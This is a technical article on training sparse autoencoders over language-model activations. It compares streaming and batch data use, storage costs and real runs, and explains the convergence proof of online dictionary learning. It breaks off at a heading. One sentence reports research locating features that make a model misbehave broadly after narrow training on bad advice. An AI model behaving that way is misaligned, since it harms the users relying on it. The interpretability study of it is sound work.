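# Streaming versus batch training of sparse autoencoders on large activation datasets

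## Sparse autoencoders and the ways to feed them data

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activity to split that activity into parts a person can interpret. It is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for every token. Each of these vectors is called an activation and serves as one training example for the SAE.

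The individual numbers in an activation seldom have a clear meaning on their own. A common explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more properties of the text than its vectors have dimensions by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as few properties are present at once. If this is right, an activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, and an SAE is an attempt to learn that list from examples. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) gave one of the early demonstrations, on models with 70 and 410 million parameters. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others have since trained SAEs with a million features or more.

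Training an SAE takes a great many activations. Computing them requires running the language model, and storing them takes thousands of times more disk space than the text they came from. Practitioners therefore have to choose between storing activations for reuse and using each one only once. Researchers faced the same choice in dictionary learning, the older problem from which SAEs descend, and proved that some streaming methods converge. Whether those proofs apply to SAEs depends on how practitioners build the networks and supply them with data.

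### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Let $x$ be an activation with $d$ numbers, and let the SAE have $n$ features, usually many more than $d$. The encoder turns $x$ into a code $z$, with one coefficient per feature:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

Here $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is a matrix of learned weights and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ a vector of learned offsets. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a feature is either off or active with a positive strength. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

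$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, d_i$$

The vectors $d_i$ are the columns of the decoder matrix, and together they form the dictionary. Classical dictionary learning has the same kind of decoder, whose columns are called atoms, but no encoder. It finds the code for each $x$ by solving a small optimization problem. An SAE replaces that optimization with one matrix multiplication, which is much faster but only approximates the solution.

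Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small. In its original form the loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The other term is the L1 penalty, the sum of the coefficients times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) points out that without this penalty the network could reproduce its input without separating anything. Halving every coefficient and doubling the length of every decoder column halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. To prevent this, researchers reset each column to length one after every update or include the column's length in the penalty. L1 also pulls every active coefficient toward zero, including those that ought to be large, and this defect is harder to remove.

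Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and imposed sparsity directly:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big)$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is a learned offset that the decoder adds back. The loss is then just the reconstruction error, and the researcher sets the number of active features directly instead of searching for a $\lambda$ that produces it. Another variant, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each feature and penalizes the number of active features. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) used JumpReLU for Google DeepMind's open suite of SAEs on the Gemma 2 models.

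The usual score for reconstruction is explained variance (EV), the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert_2^2}$$

with $\bar{x}$ the mean activation. Definitions differ, and the difference can matter when comparing runs. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, a suite of 256 SAEs on Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, divide by $\lVert x\rVert_2^2$ without subtracting the mean. If the mean accounts for half of the average squared length, an SAE with an EV of 0.70 by the formula above scores 0.85 by theirs. A high EV is also weak evidence that the features mean anything. Gao and colleagues note the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per activation. It could reconstruct everything perfectly by scattering features densely through the space,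 and would reveal no structure at all.

Dead features affect how much data a training run needs. A feature is dead when it stops activating on every example. It then stops learning too, because the main loss gives no gradient for a feature's weights when its coefficient is zero. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead after 10 million tokens without an activation. In their tests, up to 90% of features died when they took no countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by starting each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction and adding a small extra loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones missed.

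The number of features counted as dead depends on the length of the window, because a rare feature may not activate in a short one. If a feature activates independently on each token with probability $p$, the chance that it never activates over $T$ tokens is about $e^{-pT}$. A feature that activates on average once in 100,000 tokens has a 37% chance of staying inactive over 100,000 tokens, and almost no chance over 10 million. He and colleagues use the shorter window and accept about 10% inactive features, which they say include both very rare features and training failures.

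### Unique activations and presentations

Two numbers describe how a run feeds data to its SAE. $U$ is the number of unique activations used in training. $P$ is the number of presentations, meaning the number of times the optimizer receives an activation, including repeats. Each activation is therefore used $P/U$ times on average.

In batch training, the researcher collects a fixed dataset and goes through it repeatedly. $U$ stops growing when collection ends, and $P$ rises with each pass, or epoch. In one-pass training, also called streaming, the trainer uses each activation in one update and then discards it, so $P = U$ throughout. In replay, which falls between the two, the trainer holds a pool of activations, shows each one $r$ times, and keeps replacing old activations with new ones, so $U$ and $P$ both grow and $P = rU$. One billion presentations could come from ten epochs over 100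 million stored activations, one pass over a stream of one billion, or a replay pool that shows each of 250 million activations four times.

Batch training in this sense does not refer to the minibatch, the set of activations an optimizer averages over in one update. Streaming runs also use minibatches, with 4,096 activations each in Gemma Scope and 131,072 in most of the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

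The two numbers also separate two computing bills. Every unique activation needs a pass of text through the language model, while every presentation needs an update of the SAE:

$$\text{cost} \approx c_{\mathrm{LM}}\,U + c_{\mathrm{SAE}}\,P$$

plus the price of whatever storage the scheme requires. When the language model is large and the SAE small, the first term dominates and reuse looks attractive. A very wide SAE on a small model has the opposite balance.

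Streaming and batch training also differ statistically. Ten epochs over 100 million activations push the SAE toward the dictionary that best fits that sample, including its chance patterns. In a stream, each minibatch is new, so there is no fixed sample to overfit, and the loss on each minibatch, measured before the update, estimates the loss on unseen text from the same source.

### Why storage forces a choice

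A stored dataset takes $U \times d$ numbers, times the bytes per number. Activations in Llama-3.1 8B have 4,096 numbers, and at 16-bit precision each number takes two bytes, so one activation takes 8,192 bytes, or 8 KiB. He and colleagues set this against two bytes for the token of text behind it, a ratio of 4,096 to 1. (The model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens does not quite fit in two bytes, so a fairer ratio is two or three thousand. The conclusion is the same.)

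A set of 1.28 billion activations from one layer is small by current standards but takes 9.54 TiB. Storing that many from the residual stream (the running vector to which each layer adds its output) at each of the 32 layers would take about 305 TiB. A run of 136 billion activations, a size OpenAI has reached, would need about 1 PiB for one layer at this width, though the tokens used to produce them would fit on a laptop's drive.

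Besides taking up space, stored activations must be read quickly, because an SAE has only one hidden layer and finishes each update in a moment. Lieberum and colleagues found that training a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B without waiting for data requires more than 1 GiB of disk reads per second. In their timings, eight of Google's TPU chips processed a minibatch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds for an SAE with 131,000 features. At 3,584 numbers per activation and four bytes per number, that is about 1.2 GiB per second, for roughly a day if the run uses 8 billion activations.

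Google DeepMind stored its activations on disk. Eight billion activations from one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took about 100 TiB at 32-bit precision, and the whole project saved about 20 PiB. Lieberum and colleagues justify this by saying that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. Storage saved money because they trained many SAEs on the same site. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the versions with different sparsity. With the data on disk, the team could vary the sparsity separately from other settings and retrain whenever it liked. Several training jobs also shared one server, so each disk read supplied data to all of them.

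They also say that generating activations during training makes more sense when disk space is strictly limited, when fast disk access is unavailable, or when the exact settings are known in advance. The last condition presumably matters because a team could then generate each activation once and feed it to every planned SAE at the same time.

Llama Scope generated activations during training instead of storing them on disk. The language model fills a buffer in memory, the SAE draws from it in random order, and the model refills it as it empties. This let He and colleagues train an SAE on the 8-billion-parameter model with a single A100 GPU. However, training a second SAE of a different width at the same position requires computing the same activations again. They estimate that the stored approach would need about 2 TB of disk and 500 MB per second of throughput. This understates the gap,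 because at 8 KiB each, 2 TB holds about 244 million activations, or about 3% of what most Gemma Scope SAEs trained on.

Storing activations and reusing them are separate decisions. Gemma Scope kept its activations on disk, but the amount stored for each site tracks the amount each SAE trained on, which suggests that each SAE made one pass over the data. Different SAEs reused the same activations, while each one effectively read them as a stream, with $P$ close to $U$. A team could also generate activations on the fly and train on each one several times before discarding it.

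### The data budgets of real runs

Early SAEs were small enough for ordinary batch training. Cunningham and colleagues ran their language models over a public text collection, saved the activations of one layer as a dataset, and trained on 5 to 50 million of them for one to three epochs, or ten for one interpretability comparison. For their smaller model, which has 512 numbers per activation, a training run took under an hour on one GPU, and 50 million activations take about 51 GB at 16-bit precision, so storage was not a constraint.

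The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained had 16 million features and used activations from OpenAI's GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens. For the older designs used as baselines, on the much smaller GPT-2, the team still made six to eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens. Eight passes come to 51.2 billion token presentations, more than in the GPT-4 run, from less than a sixth as many tokens.

A later OpenAI run was more than three times as long. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used an SAE on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model to search for the features that make a model misbehave broadly after narrow training on bad advice. The SAE had 2.1 million features, of which 64 were active per token, and it trained on 136 billion tokens in one epoch. The average feature was therefore active about four million times during training ($64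 \times 136$ billion $/\ 2.1$ million), though some features are far rarer than others. The paper's list of training settings does not include a storage method.

| Run | Language model | Features | Unique activations | Presentations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M and 410M | mostly a few thousand or fewer | 5–50 million | 5–150 million |
| Gao and colleagues, ReLU baselines | GPT-2 small | various | 6.4 billion | 51.2 billion |
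| Gao and colleagues, largest SAE | GPT-4 | 16 million | at most 40 billion | 40 billion |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 | 16,000 to 1 million | 4–16 billion | about the same |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o base | 2.1 million | 136 billion | 136 billion |

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest open release of 2025, with SAEs of up to a million features on the Gemma 3 models. The team largely kept the first suite's training method, including its way of shuffling, but the paper reports neither a token budget nor a storage total. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the suite covers every layer of ten models, so the total must have been large. If the team had stored 8 billion activations per site at 32-bit precision, as for the first suite, one site in one layer of the 27-billion-parameter model would have taken about 156 TiB.

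Not all SAE training datasets in 2026 have grown as OpenAI's did. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Alibaba's suite for the Qwen3 models, which was trained on 90% of a 10-billion-token sample of educational web text. Each SAE was therefore trained on at most about 9 billion unique activations, close to the Gemma Scope figure from two years earlier.

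Wider dictionaries need more data, but the increase is less than proportional. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens to convergence grew roughly as $n^{0.6}$ on GPT-2 and $n^{0.65}$ on GPT-4, where $n$ is the number of features, so doubling the features required about 1.5 to 1.6 times the tokens. They add that this trend cannot continue indefinitely, because with a fixed number of features active per token, the training signal for each feature would shrink toward zero as the dictionary grew.

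### Why most large runs make one pass

The reason practitioners commonly give for not repeating data is that text is plentiful. Multiple epochs are useful when data is scarce, but public text collections hold more tokens than almost any SAE run consumes. SlimPajama, the collection behind Llama Scope, has 627 billion tokens, and even a 136-billion-token run would use only about a fifth of them. A run that ends before completing its first epoch has no repeated examples to memorize, so overfitting is not a concern.

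The argument is sound for overfitting, but it doesn't settle whether to reuse activations. The main expense is computing activations from text, so even with unlimited text, it may be better to train on each activation several times if repeats improve the autoencoder nearly as much as new examples would. This is an empirical question, and some researchers have tested it for replay. Token counts also slightly overstate how much information a stream provides, because activations from the same document resemble one another and carry less information than the same number of independent draws.

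The case for fresh data is strongest for rare features. A feature that appears once in 10 million tokens turns up about five times in a dataset of 50 million tokens, and training for ten epochs repeats those five examples ten times each. The learned decoder direction may then reflect the other contents of those five activations as much as the feature itself. A stream of 136 billion tokens contains about 13,600 different examples of it. A feature that appears once in a thousand tokens already has about 50,000 examples in the smaller dataset, and a second pass over them is unlikely to do much harm.

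### Three things that can settle

Whether streaming works as well as training on a stored dataset depends on what the researcher wants training to achieve. People who say an SAE has "converged" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

One question is whether the average loss on fresh activations stops falling as $P$ grows. This is the easiest of the three to check, and it is what Gao and colleagues mean by training SAEs to convergence. In one of their sweeps, over dictionaries of 2,048 to 65,536 features and a range of learning rates, convergence took between 0.6 and 7.9 billion tokens. They did not train their 16-million-feature SAE to convergence because they lacked the computing power.

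A dictionary has settled within a run if the direction of each decoder column $d_i$ changes little between one point in training and a much later one, as measured by cosine similarity. Even when the loss is flat, columns can keep drifting among dictionaries that reconstruct about equally well. Llama Scope (He et al.) lowered the learning rate to zero over the last fifth of training. A schedule like that stops every column from moving whether or not training has converged, so a stable dictionary is not proof of convergence.

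Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights can each reach a stable loss and a stable dictionary but still contain different features. Because feature numbering is arbitrary, researchers have to compare the runs by matching each feature in one with the most similar feature in the other, then counting the pairs above a similarity threshold. Agreement matters most to anyone who wants to treat the features as facts about the language model, since a feature that appears with one random seed but not another may reflect the training run more than the model.

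## What the convergence theorem for online dictionary learning proves

*Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (Mairal, Bach and colleagues, 2009) presents a streaming algorithm for dictionary learning and a proof that it converges. The proof shows that the loss approaches a limit as training continues, and that the dictionary gets ever closer to a set of acceptable solutions, though it may never settle on one of them. The theorem does not address whether separate runs learn the same atoms. The paper applies the algorithm to patches of photographs, but the problem has the same form as SAE training.

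### Empirical and expected cost

Let $D$ be a dictionary whose columns are the $n$ atoms $d_1, \dots, d_n$, and let $x$ be an example with $d$ numbers. The loss of $D$ on $x$ is the best trade-off between reconstruction error and L1 penalty that any code can reach:

$$\ell(x, D) = \min_{z}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Dz\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The minimum over $z$ replaces an SAE's encoder, so the loss depends only on the dictionary. Each atom must have length at most one, for the same reason that SAE training with an L1 penalty controls the length of the decoder's columns.

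Averaging the loss over the $t$ examples seen so far gives the empirical cost, and averaging it over the whole distribution that the examples come from gives the expected cost:

$$f_t(D) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \ell(x_i, D), \qquad f(D) = \mathbb{E}_x\,[\ell(x, D)]$$

The batch methods of the time minimized the empirical cost on a fixed training set and went through the whole set for every update. Mairal and colleagues aimed to minimize the expected cost instead. They borrowed an argument from Bottou and Bousquet's work on the trade-offs of learning from large datasets. The empirical cost only approximates the expected cost, so minimizing it very precisely is wasted effort, and a rough solution may do as well or better on new data.

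Neither cost is convex in the dictionary. Finding the best dictionary for fixed codes is a convex problem, and so is finding the best codes for a fixed dictionary, but optimizing both together is not. One reason is that swapping two atoms, or flipping the signs of an atom and its coefficients, leaves the cost unchanged, so a dictionary of $n$ distinct atoms has $2^n\, n!$ equally good versions. Mairal and colleagues therefore aimed to prove convergence to stationary points, where no small allowed change lowers the cost to first order. Guarantees of finding a true dictionary require much stronger assumptions about how the data arose.

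### How the algorithm discards old data

When example $x_t$ arrives, the algorithm first finds its code using the current dictionary:

$$z_t = \arg\min_{z}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x_t - D_{t-1}z\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

This is a standard regression problem known as the lasso, and the authors solve it with an existing method called LARS. The algorithm then picks a new dictionary. Minimizing the empirical cost would require recomputing the codes of all past examples for every candidate dictionary, so the algorithm minimizes a simpler function, the surrogate, which keeps each example's code as it was when the example arrived:

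$$\hat f_t(D) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x_i - D z_i\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z_i\rVert_1\Big)$$

The surrogate uses old codes, which are out of date because the dictionary has changed since they were computed. The empirical cost uses the best code for each example under the current dictionary. Any other code gives a cost at least as high, so the surrogate is never below the empirical cost. Lowering the surrogate therefore lowers an upper bound on the empirical cost.

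The surrogate still appears to depend on every past example. Expanding the square shows that it does not:

$$\hat f_t(D) = \frac{1}{t}\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(D^{\top}D\,A_t) - \mathrm{Tr}(D^{\top}B_t)\Big) + \text{a constant}$$

$$A_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} z_i z_i^{\top}, \qquad B_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} x_i z_i^{\top}$$

The constant contains the terms that don't depend on $D$, so it doesn't affect where the minimum lies. The next dictionary depends on past examples only through $A_t$, which records how strongly each pair of atoms has been active together, and $B_t$, which accumulates the examples that each atom helped to reconstruct. The algorithm adds each new example's contribution to both matrices and can then discard the example. With 256 atoms and patches of 64 pixels, $A_t$ has 65,536 entries and $B_t$ has 16,384 regardless of how many patches have been processed, while storing a million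 patches would take 64 million numbers.

This works because the reconstruction error is a squared distance, which is quadratic in $D$. *Online Nonnegative Matrix Factorization with General Divergences* (2016) points out that the surrogate can be minimized directly only when a small, fixed number of variables describes it. For other error measures, the paper uses a form of projected stochastic gradient descent, which moves the dictionary back to the nearest allowed one after each gradient step. In *Dictionary Learning for Massive Matrix Factorization*, Mensch, Mairal and colleagues (2016) found that when different examples lack different coordinates, a few running matrices no longer capture the surrogate exactly, so they had to approximate it.

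To minimize the surrogate, the algorithm goes through the atoms one at a time. With $a_j$ and $b_j$ the $j$-th columns of $A_t$ and $B_t$, it computes

$$u_j = d_j + \frac{1}{A_t[j,j]}\,(b_j - D a_j), \qquad d_j \leftarrow \frac{u_j}{\max(\lVert u_j\rVert_2,\, 1)}$$

Dividing by the maximum shortens the atom if its length exceeds one. The vector $b_j - Da_j$ points in the direction that lowers the surrogate fastest, and $1/A_t[j,j]$ scales the step. Since $A_t[j,j]$ is the sum of atom $j$'s squared coefficients so far, one more example barely moves a heavily used atom but moves a rarely used one more. If atom $j$ were never active together with another atom, $u_j$ would be $b_j / A_t[j,j]$, a weighted combination of the examples that used it.

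Online dictionary learning has no learning rate to choose. The paper relates this to second-order gradient descent, which scales each step by the curvature of the loss. In a simplified problem where the codes are given and the atoms may have any length, the dictionary update is exactly second-order gradient descent, and $A_t/t$ converges to the curvature. In practice, one cycle through the atoms per example is enough because the previous dictionary is already a good starting point.

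### A worked update

Suppose the data has two dimensions and the starting dictionary is the identity matrix, so its two atoms are $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0, 1)$. Suppose also that $\lambda = 0.1$ and the first example is $x = (1, 0.05)$. Because the atoms are perpendicular and have length one, the lasso moves each coordinate of $x$ toward zero by 0.1, stopping at zero, so the code is $z = (0.9, 0)$. The second coefficient is zero because any other value would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the reconstruction error.

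The running matrices become

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.81 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0.045 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the update of the first atom is

$$u_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{0.81}\left[\begin{pmatrix}0.9\\0.045\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}0.81\\0\end{pmatrix}\right] \approx \begin{pmatrix}1.111\\0.056\end{pmatrix}$$

Its length is about 1.112, so the algorithm scales it down to $d_1 \approx (0.999, 0.050)$. The atom now points exactly along the only example processed so far. The loss on that example falls from 0.0963 to 0.0951. The stored code is already slightly out of date, since the best code under the new dictionary is $(0.901, 0)$, but the surrogate exceeds the true loss by less than one part in 100,000.

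The second atom's update is undefined because the formula divides by $A_1[2,2]$, which is 0. No example has used the atom, so the surrogate is the same wherever the atom points. Mairal and colleagues describe an optional starting point, $A_0 = t_0 I$ and $B_0 = t_0 D_0$, that happens to avoid the problem. It acts like a few imaginary examples that favour the initial dictionary. With $t_0 = 0.001$, the value they selected for their comparison with batch training, the second atom stays at $(0, 1)$ and the first moves as before. With $t_0 = 10$, the first atom would move only to about $(1.000, 0.004)$. The imaginary examples count for less as $t$ grows, so they do not protect an atom that is never used.

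### What the proof assumes

The theorem holds under three lettered assumptions and a further condition, built into the algorithm, that the examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

Assumption A is that the data are bounded. Pixel values satisfy it automatically, because a camera's sensor has a maximum reading.

Assumption B keeps the surrogate from becoming flat in any direction by requiring the smallest eigenvalue of $A_t/t$ to stay above some constant $\kappa_1 > 0$. The diagonal entries of $A_t/t$ are the atoms' average squared coefficients. No diagonal entry of a symmetric matrix is below its smallest eigenvalue, so every atom's average squared coefficient must also stay above $\kappa_1$ throughout training. The worked example violates the assumption at the first step. According to Mairal and colleagues, it holds in practice after a few iterations if the initial dictionary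 is reasonable, such as one made of a handful of training examples.

They add that a small penalty on the squared size of the dictionary would enforce assumption B. The proof then holds, but the dictionary can still contain dead atoms. With this penalty, the best length for an atom that no example uses is zero, and an atom of length zero can never be active again. A dictionary with dead atoms can therefore be a stationary point, and an algorithm that ends there has converged in the sense of the theorem. In practice, they replace unused atoms with randomly chosen training examples. The proof covers only the basic algorithm without these replacements, which move an atom a long way in a single step.

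Assumption C is that every example has a unique best code, with some margin. Let $\Lambda$ be the set of atoms whose inner product with the leftover error $x - Dz$ is exactly $\lambda$ or $-\lambda$. These are the active atoms and any on the verge of becoming active. The smallest eigenvalue of $D_\Lambda^{\top}D_\Lambda$ must stay above a constant $\kappa_2 > 0$ for every example and every dictionary the algorithm produces. If both atoms in the worked example were $(1, 0)$, the codes $(0.9, 0)$, $(0, 0.9)$ and $(0.45, 0.45)$ would be equally good and the assumption would fail. Near-duplicate atoms cause a milder form of the same problem. For two atoms of length one with cosine similarity $s > 0$, the smallest eigenvalue is $1 - s$, so with $\kappa_2 = 0.01$ the assumption fails if two atoms with similarity above 0.99 are active together. Here too, adding a small penalty on the squared coefficients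 would enforce the assumption.

The proof also uses the exact minimum for both the code and the surrogate, and it needs a suitable penalty. Mairal and colleagues note that their algorithm also runs with non-convex penalties, such as the number of nonzero coefficients, but that no convergence theory existed for them.

### Why the cost converges

The first result, Lemma 1, is that the dictionary moves less and less:

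$$\lVert D_{t+1} - D_t\rVert = O(1/t)$$

with probability one. Adding one example to an average of $t$ examples changes the surrogate by an amount of order $1/t$. By assumption B the surrogate is a bowl with a minimum steepness, so a slight change in its shape can shift its lowest point only slightly. More precisely, the step is at most $c_t/\kappa_1$, where $c_t$ measures how fast the change in the surrogate varies from one dictionary to another and shrinks like $1/t$. A small $\kappa_1$ permits large steps.

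Proposition 1 establishes that the expected cost is smooth. This is not obvious, because the cost contains a minimum over codes, and the best code changes as the dictionary changes. When the best code is unique, as assumption C provides, a classical theorem of Danskin permits treating it as fixed when taking the derivative:

$$\nabla_D\, \ell(x, D) = -(x - Dz^*)\,z^{*\top}$$

where $z^*$ is the best code for $x$ under $D$. The gradient of the expected cost is the average of this expression over the data, and it changes at a bounded rate as $D$ moves.

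Proposition 2 is the convergence of the cost. The proof follows the surrogate's value at the current dictionary, $\hat f_t(D_t)$, and splits its change from one step to the next into three parts:

$$\hat f_{t+1}(D_{t+1}) - \hat f_t(D_t) = \underbrace{\hat f_{t+1}(D_{t+1}) - \hat f_{t+1}(D_t)}_{\text{gain from updating}} + \underbrace{\frac{\ell(x_{t+1}, D_t) - f_t(D_t)}{t+1}}_{\text{surprise of a new example}} - \underbrace{\frac{\hat f_t(D_t) - f_t(D_t)}{t+1}}_{\text{staleness of old codes}}$$

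Updating the dictionary cannot increase the surrogate, because $D_{t+1}$ minimizes it. The staleness term cannot increase the value either, because the surrogate is never below the empirical cost. Only the new example can increase the value.

Because $x_{t+1}$ is drawn independently of the past examples, its expected loss under $D_t$ is the expected cost $f(D_t)$, so the expected surprise is $(f(D_t) - f_t(D_t))/(t+1)$. The numerator measures how much worse the dictionary does on new data than on the data used to train it. Since $D_t$ depends on all the past examples, the usual law for averages of independent quantities does not apply directly to this difference. The proof instead uses a result on empirical processes that bounds the difference between $f$ and $f_t$ for all allowed dictionaries at once. The largest such difference shrinks on average like $1/\sqrt{t}$. Dividing by $t+1$ gives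 a term of order $t^{-3/2}$, and the sum of these terms over an infinite run is finite.

A nonnegative random process whose expected increases have a finite sum is a quasi-martingale, and a theorem of Fisk guarantees that it converges with probability one. So $\hat f_t(D_t)$ converges to a limit. The same theorem implies that the staleness terms have a finite sum. Since the sum of $1/(t+1)$ is infinite, the gap between the surrogate and empirical costs must come arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. By Lemma 1, the gap changes too slowly to keep moving away from zero, so it converges to zero. The empirical cost approaches the expected cost uniformly over all dictionaries, so $f(D_t)$ converges to the same limit as the surrogate.

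Proposition 3 states that, with probability one, the distance between the dictionary $D_t$ and the set of stationary points of the expected cost goes to zero. The proof takes a subsequence of steps along which $A_t/t$, $B_t/t$ and hence $D_t$ converge. At the limiting dictionary the surrogate equals the expected cost, and everywhere else it is at least as high. Since both functions are smooth, they have the same gradient at that dictionary. The limiting dictionary minimizes the surrogate, so no small allowed change lowers the surrogate to first order, and because the gradients match, the same is true of the expected cost.

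### What stationarity leaves open

Approaching a set of stationary points is weaker than approaching one particular point in it. If the stationary points were isolated, the dictionary would settle at one of them, because its shrinking steps would eventually be too small to cross the gaps. But stationary points can form continuous families. Suppose the examples are spread evenly around a circle and the dictionary has two atoms. Rotating both atoms by the same angle leaves the expected cost unchanged, so every rotated copy of a stationary dictionary is also stationary. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the two atoms rotating forever at a constant cost.

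Lemma 1 does not rule this out, and Mairal and colleagues remark that the bound "does not ensure the convergence" of the dictionary. Steps of order $1/t$ have squares with a finite sum, but the steps themselves need not. If each step has length $c/t$, the path between $t = 10^6$ and $t = 10^9$ has length

$$\sum_{t=10^6}^{10^9}\frac{c}{t} \approx c\,\ln(1000) \approx 6.9\,c$$

An atom of length one can become perpendicular to its old direction by travelling only $\pi/2 \approx 1.57$, so $c = 0.23$ would be enough for this to happen over those 999 million examples. A researcher who compared neighbouring checkpoints would see almost none of the change, because near the end of that stretch a million further examples allow a path of only about $0.001c$.

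The figure of $6.9c$ is a worst case in which every step points the same way. If the steps had independent random directions, they would mostly cancel, and the typical displacement over the same stretch would be about $0.001c$. Real training presumably falls between these extremes, since successive updates share almost all of their history through $A_t$ and $B_t$. The theorem does not narrow this range, so finding out whether a dictionary has settled requires measurements over long stretches of training.

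The limit of the cost is also not necessarily the lowest possible cost, and it may differ between runs because different random starts can lead to different stationary points. Even if two runs reached the same cost, their dictionaries could differ by more than the order and signs of the atoms.

### The experiments against batch training

To test the algorithm, Mairal and colleagues drew 1.25 million patches at random from a public collection of photographs. They trained on one million and kept the rest for testing. The patches came in three formats:

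| Dataset | Patch | Numbers per patch | Atoms | Active atoms per patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 × 8, black and white | 64 | 256 | about 10 |
| B | 12 × 12, colour | 432 | 512 | about 40 |
| C | 16 × 16, black and white | 256 | 1,024 | about 40 |

The batch method was the same program set to use the whole training set at each iteration, so differences in programming quality did not affect the comparison. The experiment used all one million patches and subsets of 10,000 and 100,000, and plotted the objective function on the test patches against computing time on a single processor core. The online version outperformed the batch version for every training set size and level of precision, and the paper calls the difference dramatic in many situations. On the full training set, the batch method had to find codes for all one million patches before each dictionary update, while the online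 version, which took 512 patches at a time, made about 1,950 updates in one pass.

The new algorithm's advantage over stochastic gradient descent was mostly that it needed less tuning. Gradient descent did about as well with a carefully tuned learning rate of the form $a/(512t + b)$. Finding good values of $a$ and $b$ took a search over powers of ten and then a finer one, and values slightly too small gave worse final results on dataset C. The new algorithm also had settings, including one that gives newer examples more weight, but changing them made little difference. The experiments used refined versions of the algorithm, which the convergence proof does not strictly cover.

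Each curve was an average over three random initializations. The three runs reached very similar costs, and the variance between them was insignificant after ten seconds of computing. This is evidence that the loss is reproducible, but Mairal and colleagues did not report whether the three dictionaries contained the same atoms, so it doesn't show whether the features are reproducible too.

In a larger demonstration, online dictionary learning removed printed text from a 12-megapixel photograph. The program learned 256 atoms from two passes over about 7 million undamaged colour patches. This took about 8 minutes on an eight-core computer, or about 29,000 patches per second. Earlier work on the same task had learned its dictionaries in batch mode from 200,000 patches.

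Later datasets were large enough to make the online method slow too. Mensch and colleagues applied it to 2 terabytes of brain scans, with 2.4 million examples of 200,000 numbers each. It took about 30 hours to converge with strong regularization and 100 hours with weak regularization. Their variant, which read a random twelfth of each example's coordinates at every step, took 3 and 10 hours. Reading part of each example also worked better here than reading fewer examples in full. In a similar computing time, their variant on half of the data came closer to the result of the full run, with less noisy brain maps, than the original method did on a twentieth of the data.

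### Using a stored dataset more than once

The theorem applies to stored data as well as streamed data. If a program draws examples at random, with replacement, from a stored set of $N$, they are independent draws from the uniform distribution over that set. The proof then still applies, but the dictionary approaches the stationary points of the empirical cost $f_N$ instead of those of the expected cost. How much that matters depends on how well the $N$ examples represent the rest of the data. In practice, Mairal and colleagues shuffle the training set and cycle through it, which approximates random draws and, they report, works well.

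They give specific advice for repeated visits. If the program treats a returning example as new, $A_t$ and $B_t$ will contain it twice, once with a code from an early, poor dictionary. For a small dataset they recommend storing each example's last code and replacing its contribution on the next visit:

$$A_t = A_{t-1} + z_{\text{new}}z_{\text{new}}^{\top} - z_{\text{old}}z_{\text{old}}^{\top}, \qquad B_t = B_{t-1} + x\,z_{\text{new}}^{\top} - x\,z_{\text{old}}^{\top}$$

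Every example then counts exactly once from the second pass on, with its most recent code. The procedure now differs from a batch method only in the order of its work, because it minimizes the joint cost of dictionary and codes over the stored set, improving one block of variables at a time.

Storing all the codes is impractical for a large dataset, so they suggest an approximation that avoids this. The program keeps a second pair of matrices that starts from zero at the beginning of each pass and replaces the main pair at the end. The main matrices therefore never include codes more than two passes old. During the third pass, for example, they hold the contributions of the second pass and of the third so far, but none from the first.

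### How fast it converges

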